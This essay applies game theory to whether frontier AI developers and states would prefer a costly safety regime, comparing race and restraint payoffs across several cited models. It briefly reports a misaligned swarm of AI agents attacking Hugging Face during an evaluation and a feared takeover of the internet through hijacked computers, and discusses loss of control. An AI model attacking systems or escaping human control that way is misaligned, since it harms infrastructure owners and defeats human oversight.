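# When every major AI developer and state could prefer a costly safety regime

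## What it takes for every powerful actor to gain

A costly safety regime is a set of rules that makes AI development safer but reduces capability, speed or revenue for the developers and states that accept it. Examples include a cap on the size of training runs and a compulsory wait for outside testing before each release. The harms considered here range from the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism to loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer stop or correct them.

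No authority has power over both the United States and China, so nobody can impose a safety regime on every leading developer. For the regime to work, each powerful company and state has to prefer being inside it to being outside, and has to keep complying once its rivals have slowed down. A regime can easily meet one of these requirements and fail the other. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes fairly exactly when that happens.

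### Who would have to agree, and to what

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. China has dozens of developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are the best known abroad, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all maintain model families, and in June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. An agreement would be harder to arrange among Chinese developers than among the three leading American companies, because a Chinese firm that few people were watching can become a serious competitor within a year. The American companies also can't count on keeping a large lead. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S*, reported in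 September that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap.

The American and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI but have promised each other little so far. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Neither measure limits what anyone may build. Donald Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A few days later, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia backed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the administration's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism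 and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force.

These actors might give up capability, speed or revenue, depending on the rule. A limit on training scale, meaning the computing power that goes into a single model, would make their models less capable than they could otherwise be. A limit on automated research would slow their progress. AI systems now do a good part of building their successors, a process that researchers call recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), names this process as the main reason AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer. Rules on release dates would mostly reduce revenue, because a finished model earns nothing during testing while a rival's model is on sale.

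Amodei proposes pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work keeps up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. It outlines legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators with employee-like access inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. Amodei adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but objects that a company that races to set a good example also leads everyone else to race.

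### Joining and complying

A change is a Pareto improvement when it leaves no actor worse off and at least one better off, compared with a stated baseline. Much of the disagreement over AI regimes is about which baseline to use. The relevant one is the actor's outside option, which is what it can expect if it refuses the regime or the regime collapses, rather than the present, which no actor can choose to keep. For AI developers at the end of 2026, the outside option is an unregulated race that may well lead somewhere worse than today. A rule that slows a profitable business down therefore doesn't necessarily leave that business worse off.

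Amodei thinks the damage from misaligned AI agents could grow quickly. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, doing minimal economic damage. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a guess by an executive with a product to sell. But Karpf (2026), who wants Amodei to have much less say over the pace of frontier AI, also warns in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a handful of unencumbered companies racing for market share and investors' cash is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes."

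An economic reason to expect too little safety from such a race is that a company pays for its own precautions, while everyone, including its rivals, benefits from the reduced danger. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that each actor may therefore underinvest and rely on the caution of others, as countries do with climate change. This can happen even when every actor understands the problem.

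A regime meant to last must meet two conditions. The participation condition holds when each actor expects to do at least as well under the regime as under its outside option, a world without the regime. The compliance condition holds when no member gains by cheating while the others comply. A regime can meet the first condition and fail the second, because a company can sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still do best by secretly speeding up once the others have slowed.

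### An example with two equal rivals

Suppose two equally capable developers, A and B, are competing to build a transformative AI system. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 120 and the loser gets 40. The loser still gets something because a safe and powerful AI benefits people who did not build it. The difference of 80 is the winner's advantage. If there is a disaster, both get 0. These numbers are invented, and they could measure money or anything else the developers care about.

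If both race, each wins half the time and disaster has a 20% chance. Each can expect 0.8 × (½ × 120 + ½ × 40) = 64.

If both restrain themselves, each still wins half the time, but restraint reduces its payoff by 10 whether it wins or loses. The chance of disaster falls to 2%, so each expects 0.98 × (80 − 10) = 68.6.

If A races while B holds back, A wins 90% of the time, and the chance of disaster is 15%. A expects 0.85 × (0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 40) = 95.2. B, whose restraint lowers its payoff by 10, expects 0.85 × (0.1 × 120 + 0.9 × 40 − 10) = 32.3.

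| Choices | Chance of disaster | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 2% | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| A races, B restrains | 15% | 95.2 | 32.3 |
| A restrains, B races | 15% | 32.3 | 95.2 |
| Both race | 20% | 64 | 64 |

The regime is a Pareto improvement on the race, since each rival gains 4.6 from it. It meets the participation condition, provided that a refusal by either side means both race. But neither side will keep to it, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. If B complies, A gets 95.2 by racing and 68.6 by complying. If B races, A gets 64 by racing and 32.3 by complying. B is in the same position.

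Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Its only equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone) is the mutual race. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, states the general result for any number of actors. If each actor does better by defecting whatever the others do, the only equilibrium of a single play is universal defection, even when universal cooperation would leave everyone better off. Dasdan verified the proof by machine, so people can only dispute whether the real AI race has these payoffs.

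Lowering the regime's cost does not help much. Rivals do better under mutual restraint than in a mutual race as long as restraint costs each of them less than about 14.7. But even if restraint cost nothing, each rival would get 78.4, well short of the 95.2 available to a lone racer. Most of the temptation to cheat comes from the winner's advantage over the loser. If both ended up with 80, neither rival would have a reason to cheat, because a lone racer would expect 68, slightly less than the 68.6 from complying.

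In the same example, if one side holds back while the other races, the chance of disaster falls from 20% to 15%, which is good for both. But the side that holds back drops from 64 to 32.3, while its rival rises from 64 to 95.2. This is the public-good problem that Blomquist and colleagues describe, with an added penalty for the careful side, which also loses most of its chance of winning.

Participation is more fragile than the table suggests because it depends on what each actor believes. Suppose a government accepts every number except the 20% chance of disaster from a mutual race, which it puts at 5%. It then expects 76 from racing and 68.6 from the regime, so it has no reason to sign. With the other figures unchanged, the regime is worth joining only for an actor who puts that chance above roughly 14%. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported that Trump has repeatedly dismissed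 fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has taken a more measured tone and said that the technology must develop under human control. If those remarks reflect what the two men believe, the same treaty could be a gain to one of them and a loss to the other.

The outside option also depends on what the others do after a refusal. The figure of 64 applies if the deal collapses when either side stays out. If B would restrain itself anyway, A's outside option is 95.2, and A has every reason to let B do so alone. A clause under which the rules bind nobody until all the essential parties have joined would bring A's outside option back down to 64. Such a clause is easy to write for two rivals, but with three American companies and many Chinese ones, somebody has to decide who counts as essential. A larger group can also make cheating more attractive. Dasdan recounts the economist Thomas Schelling's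 point that, in games with many players, if the private gain from defecting and the total harm it does are both fixed, each actor bears a smaller share of that harm as the group grows.

### Penalties, or a worse danger

One way out of the dilemma is to punish cheating. The gain from cheating on a compliant rival is 95.2 − 68.6 = 26.6. If a cheater has a 70% chance of being caught, a penalty of 38 lowers its payoff by 0.7 × 38 = 26.6 on average, which exactly cancels the gain. Any larger penalty makes compliance the better choice. Halving the chance of being caught would double the penalty needed.

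That figure assumes that the cheater is penalized whatever happens next. If the penalty comes only after the race is over, a cheater whose race ended in disaster never bears it, so the penalty would have to be about 44.7 to deter cheating equally well. It may also be impossible to punish a cheater who has won a decisive race. The 70% therefore has to be the chance of catching a cheater in time, which is much harder than catching one eventually.

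The penalty might also simply be the end of cooperation. Dasdan notes that when rivals interact repeatedly, the prospect of retaliation can sustain restraint if they are patient enough and detect and punish violations well enough. In the example this threat is weak, because a cheater loses only 4.6 per round from a return to mutual racing. Even with certain and immediate detection, it would take nearly six such rounds to outweigh the gain from one successful cheat. It's doubtful that an AI race has six rounds, and if the winner of one round can shut its rivals out for good, they cannot retaliate later.

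The other way out requires a greater danger but no penalty. If the chance of disaster is 50% when both race and 45% when one does, with every other number unchanged, mutual restraint still brings 68.6 each.

| Choices | Chance of disaster | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 2% | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| A races, B restrains | 45% | 61.6 | 20.9 |
| A restrains, B races | 45% | 20.9 | 61.6 |
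| Both race | 50% | 40 | 40 |

A now gets 61.6 by cheating on a compliant B, less than the 68.6 it would get by complying. A is as self-interested as before, and still wins 90% of the time if it races alone, but the prize is too often worth nothing. If B races, though, A should race too, since 40 is better than 20.9. This is a trust game, in which each side does best by matching the other's choice. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a hare alone but need each other to catch a stag. The idea that an arms race need not be a prisoner's dilemma is an old one. As Dasdan points out, the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed rivalry between states partly as a stag hunt.

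A trust game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and a mutual race, and which one the rivals reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these payoffs, A should hold back only if it thinks B is at least 73% likely to do the same. Two rivals who would both prefer mutual restraint can therefore keep racing because each doubts the other. Evidence of the other side's intentions and conduct helps, even without a threat.

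A penalty just above 38 in the original example produces the same kind of game. Neither side gains by cheating on a compliant rival, but if its rival races, a side still gets about 37 by racing too and risking the penalty, compared with 32.3 by holding back. Only a penalty above about 45 would make restraint the better choice whatever the other side did. So even a regime with real sanctions may depend on its members' confidence in one another, especially early on.

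### What remains open

Whether every actor can gain depends on the danger, the value of winning the race and what the actors give up through restraint. Any estimate of these could be several times too high or too low. The chance of disaster in a mutual race is 20% in one table and 50% in the other. Serious people disagree about the real figure by more than that, and some in government would put it near zero.

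The actors then have to divide the gain. In the first table, restraint makes the pair better off by 9.2 in total, and since they are equals, each gets half. Real rivals are a leader (the actor ahead in AI capability) and a follower (the actor behind it), and a rule that suits one can easily hurt the other. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." That is a good offer to Washington, but it would leave Beijing safer and still in second place. Karpf observes that Amodei's own company is currently winning the commercial race, so its competitors presumably see a similar drawback. A side payment (money, technology, market access or another concession that makes the regime worthwhile for an actor) might make such a deal a gain for everyone, if the parties can agree on the terms.

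A deal that everyone prefers can still collapse. In the prisoner's dilemma, both rivals can sign in good faith, but each knows that the other will soon stand to gain 26.6 units by cheating. This is a commitment problem, in which a party can't make a believable promise because it will later have reason to break it. How far penalties can solve this depends heavily on the detection lag, the time between the start of a violation and when others can see it and respond. If that lag is longer than the time a cheater needs to win, even a very large penalty won't deter cheating.

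## The case that rivals will race whatever the danger

Some people conclude that no costly safety regime can suit every powerful actor. They argue that the first to build much stronger AI may dominate everyone else for good, that holding back gives a rival that chance, and that nobody can check in time whether a rival is keeping its promises. Even some who think AI could end in mass death expect the race to go on.

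### The argument from a decisive lead

*The Free World Must Prevail* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) is an early statement of this view. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI systems quickly improve their own successors. Even nuclear weapons might not protect the country that is behind, because the leader could locate its submarines, sabotage its missiles with tiny drones and shoot down whatever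 remained.

On this argument, a government that doesn't take superintelligence seriously won't make sacrifices for safety, while one that does will also see that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind forever. The belief that might lead both sides to negotiate a treaty therefore also gives each a strong reason to break it. Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful" and contrasts it with nuclear arms control in the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so a cheater who built more would have gained little. If both had disarmed completely, either could have overwhelmed the other with a secret crash programme. Aschenbrenner expects an AI agreement to be about as fragile as a world without nuclear weapons.

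Checking compliance would also be unusually hard. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets.

The view has powerful supporters in 2026. In September, a day after Amodei called for slower development, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and that the people raising alarms were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted some guardrails but said that losing America's edge to China would threaten national security. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump.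 Chinese state media described Amodei's proposal as an American containment strategy (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*), so each side suspected that a slowdown would serve the other. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged global cooperation unlikely before a major incident.

Amodei accepts part of the argument. He rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, and his plan for coordinating with China on safety would keep American export controls in place.

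Much of this is an argument against slowing down alone. Holding back while a rival races is a bad choice, as both examples in the first section showed. But a slowdown only gives China an advantage if China doesn't match it. Ruling out a mutual agreement also requires showing that each side would break it and that the other couldn't respond in time.

### RAND's model of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when that would be true. Their report for RAND, an American research organisation, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thought on most or all economic and military tasks.

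Two countries choose at the same moment between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. One of them will certainly build AGI first. The first gets A and the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which covers loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction and conflict between great powers. A country can then expect the following:

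| Its own choice | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | ½A + ½B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerated | (1 − x)A + xB − c | ½A + ½B − c |

Accelerating gains a country (½ − x)(A − B) − c if its rival keeps to the baseline pace. If the rival is already accelerating, the gain is (½ − x)(A − B), which is always positive when coming first is better. The cost c drops out because the rival's choice has already imposed it on both countries, so joining in adds no danger.

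The countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma if (½ − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and in a trust game, which RAND calls a coordination game, if c is greater. With the figures from the first section (A = 120 for the winner, B = 40 for the loser and x = 10% for a lone restrainer's chance of winning), the threshold is 0.4 × 80 = 32. If c is 20, a lone racer gets 92, more than the 80 from mutual restraint. If c is 40, it gets only 72.

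Mutual restraint is better than a mutual race by exactly c in both games, so both countries would gain from a regime if there were any danger at all, and the only obstacle is compliance. The RAND model therefore does not support the claim that no regime can suit everyone. But this result partly depends on the assumption that neither side gives anything up when both choose restraint, and under a costly regime they would.

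#### Returns along the way

In a second version, the countries play round after round until AGI arrives. In each round there is a probability p that it does not arrive, and both countries then earn something from ordinary progress. Each earns C if both keep to the baseline and D if both accelerate, while a country accelerating alone earns F. If each country picks one pace and sticks to it, mutual restraint is stable when

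((1 − p)/p) × [(½ − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier when the baseline payoff before AGI is higher, AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, the first-mover advantage is modest and the danger is high. But a long wait for AGI helps only if restraint yields about as much per round as racing alone. A faster developer will usually have better products to sell, so F is probably greater than C, in which case a long wait makes restraint harder. Suppose p is 90% and a lone racer gets just 1 more per round than it would under restraint. It can expect nine such rounds before AGI arrives, so c has to exceed 41 rather than 32 to make restraint stable.

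#### Retaliation

The countries can also respond to each other. RAND considers a strategy in which both start at the baseline, and if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on. Nobody can know in advance which round will be the last. If the countries knew, both would race in that round because retaliation would no longer be possible, then in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

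This changes the numbers a great deal. If we ignore the interim returns and assume each country sees a violation after one round, a cheater gets its advantage only if AGI arrives in that round. Otherwise it has only started a mutual race. Restraint is then stable if c is greater than (1 − p) × 32, or 3.2 when p is 90%. If violations take five rounds to notice, c has to exceed about 13, and if nobody notices them, the threshold returns to 32. Repeated play looked much less promising in the first section because each round there had its own prize.

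Interim returns matter here too. When AGI is very unlikely to arrive in any one round, the main requirement is that C exceed D, meaning that restraint by everyone brings higher interim returns than racing by everyone. This is much easier to satisfy than C exceeding F, but RAND does not estimate whether the real AI industry meets it. The model also keeps p the same however fast the countries move, although racing would presumably bring AGI sooner and leave less time to respond.

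#### What each side believes

All these results assume that the two countries agree about the prize and the danger. Abraham and colleagues list different perceptions, unequal payoffs and private information among the things they leave out, and these could easily decide whether the countries race. One government that thinks the danger is small is enough to cause a race. Suppose China put c at 40 and the United States put it at 20. China would be willing to hold back if the United States did, but the United States would accelerate anyway, and China, knowing this, would accelerate too.

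Beliefs about timing have a similar effect. A government that expects AGI within months has less reason to fear retaliation than one that expects it in twenty years. RAND therefore advises establishing a shared understanding of the risks and ways for each side to verify what the other is doing.

### How a race erodes safety

Countries in RAND's model can only choose between two speeds. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model in which teams of developers choose how careful to be. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that this AI works equals the winner's level of safety, and if it doesn't work, it causes a disaster. The higher μ is, the more skill matters relative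 to cutting corners.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1, while the team doesn't care who wins if e is 0.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or full safety if that figure is above 1. When all capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by e, up to full safety, so it takes less care when its lead is small. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that a two-year lead would leave time for safety work and a two-month lead would leave none.

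With μ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and more knowledge of capabilities tend to raise the risk, but there are exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. Adding teams can also make the race safer if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

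The finding about knowledge would be awkward for a safety regime, since inspections may reveal how far each developer has got. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, show that it depends on the older model's extreme assumption that a team with even the tiniest lead in its score is certain to win. Their own model has two competitors and leaves the result partly to chance. It includes a parameter for decisiveness, which is how much a small lead in performance raises the probability of winning.

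Public information leads rivals to cut corners if they find that they are close together, and to compete less if they find that they are far apart. It is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, the second effect is stronger, so openness makes everyone safer. Emery and colleagues also assume that the loser's AI can cause disasters. This makes the race more dangerous because losers tend to be the less capable developers, who cut more corners, and because each side is tempted to rely on the other's precautions.

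So the more strongly someone believes that a few months' lead will decide everything, the more reason they have to race and to worry about inspections as well as cheating. In both models, the competitors choose their precautions separately, without an agreement. The models therefore show why an unregulated race could be very dangerous, which is a reason to want a regime. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging teams and agreeing to take more precautions than the race would otherwise allow.

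### What the argument depends on

A large enough gap between winning and losing can make racing worthwhile even when a mutual race has a 50% chance of disaster. The rivals in the second example in the first section faced that risk and were in a trust game. If losing is worth 0 instead of 40, making defeat as bad as disaster, each side can expect 49 when both show restraint but 59.4 when it races alone, so the trust game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

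The same change also gives each side less reason to join the regime. In the first example, where a mutual race had a 20% chance of disaster, it cuts each side's gain from the regime from 4.6 to 1. If restraint lowered each side's payoff by 12 rather than 10, neither would want the regime even if both were sure to comply. This is the strongest argument that no costly regime can suit everyone, and it depends heavily on how bad losing would be.

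*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If losing were less bad, so that the loser got 100 in the RAND model instead of 40, the danger needed to escape the prisoner's dilemma would fall from 32 to 8. Ordinary rivalry could still defeat a regime if the danger were small. A mistaken belief in a decisive prize could also defeat one. Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they think AI can do, whether or not they are right.

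The race argument also requires that whoever makes the decision stands to lose little from disaster. That could be because the danger is small, which seems to be Trump's view, or because other people would bear most of the harm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that companies that deploy AI agents nobody has properly checked keep the gains while society bears the risk. If an accident did 200 units of harm but only 20 fell on the responsible company, racing could be rational for the company and terrible for everyone else. Liability laws can make the company pay for more of the harm. Loss of control is different because a government can't shift the harm to others if its own country is ruined.

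When the danger is high enough to create a trust game, a country in the RAND model should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is above 32/c. This threshold is 80% when c is 40 and 50% when c is 64. The claim that rivals will always race can then help make itself true, because a country that believes it will race too. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes this objection to Aschenbrenner's story, arguing that it makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. The objection is good in a trust game but much weaker in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would race whatever it believed about the other.

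Even the familiar reply that "if they race, we have to race too" depends on RAND's assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer added more than 32 to the harm, a country would do better to hold back even while its rival raced.

Finally, the argument requires the race to be something like a single irreversible move. If rivals can see each step in AI progress and speed up again before a cheater wins, the RAND figures show that even a modest danger can support restraint. The argument still holds in full if a secret programme can produce a decisive system before anyone notices. In either case, the revenue a cheater earns along the way counts against restraint.

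In the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps makes an argument for speed that doesn't depend on a decisive prize. She argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states don't know what their rivals can do and may miscalculate, and that a faster and more transparent race could shorten it. Brundage objects that competition already makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Kreps's argument seems weak as a defence of the present race, because rivals who think they are competing for lasting dominance have little reason to be transparent.

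Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States manage the danger by staying far enough ahead to slow down at critical moments. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

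## The case that shared danger makes restraint self-interested

Anyone who wants to race because the winner will dominate the world must think that AI will be extraordinarily powerful. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that people who think this should fear the race itself. They grant two premises of the racing argument: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about their own survival. If both are true, they argue, a race is so dangerous that each state would rather hold back as long as it expected its rival to do the same, which would make the race a trust game.

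### Why a decisive prize makes the race dangerous

Katzke and Futerman worry first that a race could lead to war, because a nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip factories before the rival's system is finished. They cite a war game in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict. A racing state could avoid an attack if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, but then they wouldn't be racing either. It could try to keep the project secret, but enormous data centres are hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold off because they thought they could still win, but a race that close leaves no time for safety. Better security would stop rivals from stealing the work and erasing the state's lead, but it would also give them more reason to attack.

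Loss of control is the second danger. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. And an advantage is only decisive if AI improves too fast for rivals to respond, but that speed would also leave very little time to work out how to control it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but argue that it is more likely, and worse, if the premises of the racing argument are true.

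They also warn that whoever controlled such a system could dominate their own country, so an American victory might end American democracy. This seems a weaker reason for restraint, because a leader who expects to control the system may not mind.

To illustrate the resulting game, Katzke and Futerman give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore think checks on compliance could work even if they were far from perfect.

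But that result relies on a lone racer gaining very little. If a lone racer got 9, a state would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would show restraint, and if the payoff were more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. A more decisive advantage makes winning more valuable as well as more dangerous, so restraint is self-interested only if the danger is large compared with the prize, as in the RAND model.

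One of their own examples shows how a state that cares only about survival could still race. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, and it considers that just as bad as losing control. The United States will go ahead unless an agreement brings the chance of China building it below 10%.

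The kind of danger the rivals face also matters. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, the United States and China start in a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding destabilising new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear once Root adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. This complicates the argument from war, because a rival's possible attack may be a reason to hurry, while a danger that grows for both sides whoever is ahead is a reason for both to slow down.

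### Making the prize smaller

Another way out of the prisoner's dilemma is to argue that winning is worth less than racers think. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff when both race to 1 because of the danger, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone.

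They give several reasons for the second change. Domination may require a very wide lead, such as capability level 30 against level 15, and a lead of one level might be worth little. A wide lead is hard to keep when rivals can steal models, and AI companies' security is generally thought to reach only the second or third of five security levels, well short of what would stop a determined state. Rivals can also sabotage a project that frightens them. Recursive self-improvement might create a wide enough lead, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and then no state would dominate.

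With the new numbers, a lone racer does no better than it would under mutual restraint. Restraint is therefore only barely stable, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on the further benefits of cooperation to make it the better choice. They take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. In 2025 they could also argue that no race to AGI had started, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI. That is harder to argue now that Trump openly treats AI as a contest to be won.

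### When a mutual pause is stable

How bad would a disaster have to be, compared with the prize, for restraint to be the better choice? Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out an answer for two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Four variables decide the result:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 when the two are level.
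- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of disaster, C, is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be for both sides. A safe win is worth 1, and C can be larger than that.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects how little anyone knows about what superintelligence requires. The lower it is, the more reliably the more capable side wins.

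A state gets 1 for a safe win, 1 − W for a safe loss and −C for a disaster. The winner's system is safe if the winner paused, and safe with probability s if it raced. Roussel and colleagues set s at 0.85 based on expert surveys, so a win by a state that raced has a 15% chance of causing disaster.

If both states choose the same policy, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a state that pauses is worth an extra 1 − s of capability, or 0.15. Write p for a state's own chance of winning when both choose the same policy, and b for (1 − s)/σ. It should pause alongside a rival that pauses if

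C ≥ W(1 − p)(1 − e^(−b))/(1 − s) − 1,

and it should pause even against a rival that races if

C ≥ sW(1 − p)(e^b − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

Both thresholds are higher when there is more to win, and lower for a state that is likely to win anyway.

#### Two equal states

For two equal states with W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, p is ½ and b is 1.5. The first threshold is about 1.6 (0.5 × 0.777/0.15 − 1), and the second is about 8.9 (0.85 × 0.5 × 3.48/0.15 − 1).

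Losing safely is worth 0 here, so C measures how much worse disaster is than losing. A mutual pause is stable if the gap between disaster and losing is at least 1.6 times the gap between losing and winning. For a state to pause while its rival races, that ratio has to reach 8.9. A government that thinks losing would be as bad as disaster has a C of 0 and will race.

Between the two thresholds, the states are in a trust game. When C is 2, each state gets 0.5 if both pause and 0.125 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets −0.06 and the racer gets 0.45. A state should therefore pause only if it is at least 79% confident that its rival will. When C is 5, it needs to be only about 20% confident. Katzke and Futerman are right that a great enough danger makes high confidence unnecessary, but a state still needs high confidence when the danger is only just great enough to create a trust game.

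These figures are sensitive to the assumptions. If W falls to 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. With W back at 1, doubling the uncertainty σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then gives a state less of an advantage, and a lone racer wins 68% of the time instead of 82%. But if racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, a mutual pause would be stable only if C were above about 2.9.

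#### A leader and a follower

Roussel and colleagues call the possible situations "worlds." With the same values of W, s and σ, their formulas give these ranges for C:

| World | What the states do | C when they are level | C when the gap is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
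| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

A gap of 0.2 is slightly more than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing alone, and it gives the leader an 88% chance of winning if both choose the same policy. The leader's threshold for joining a mutual pause falls below zero. If its rival paused, the leader would pause too, even if disaster were no worse than defeat, because it will probably win anyway and racing would only add risk. The follower's threshold rises from 1.6 to 3.6 because the follower has little to lose by gambling.

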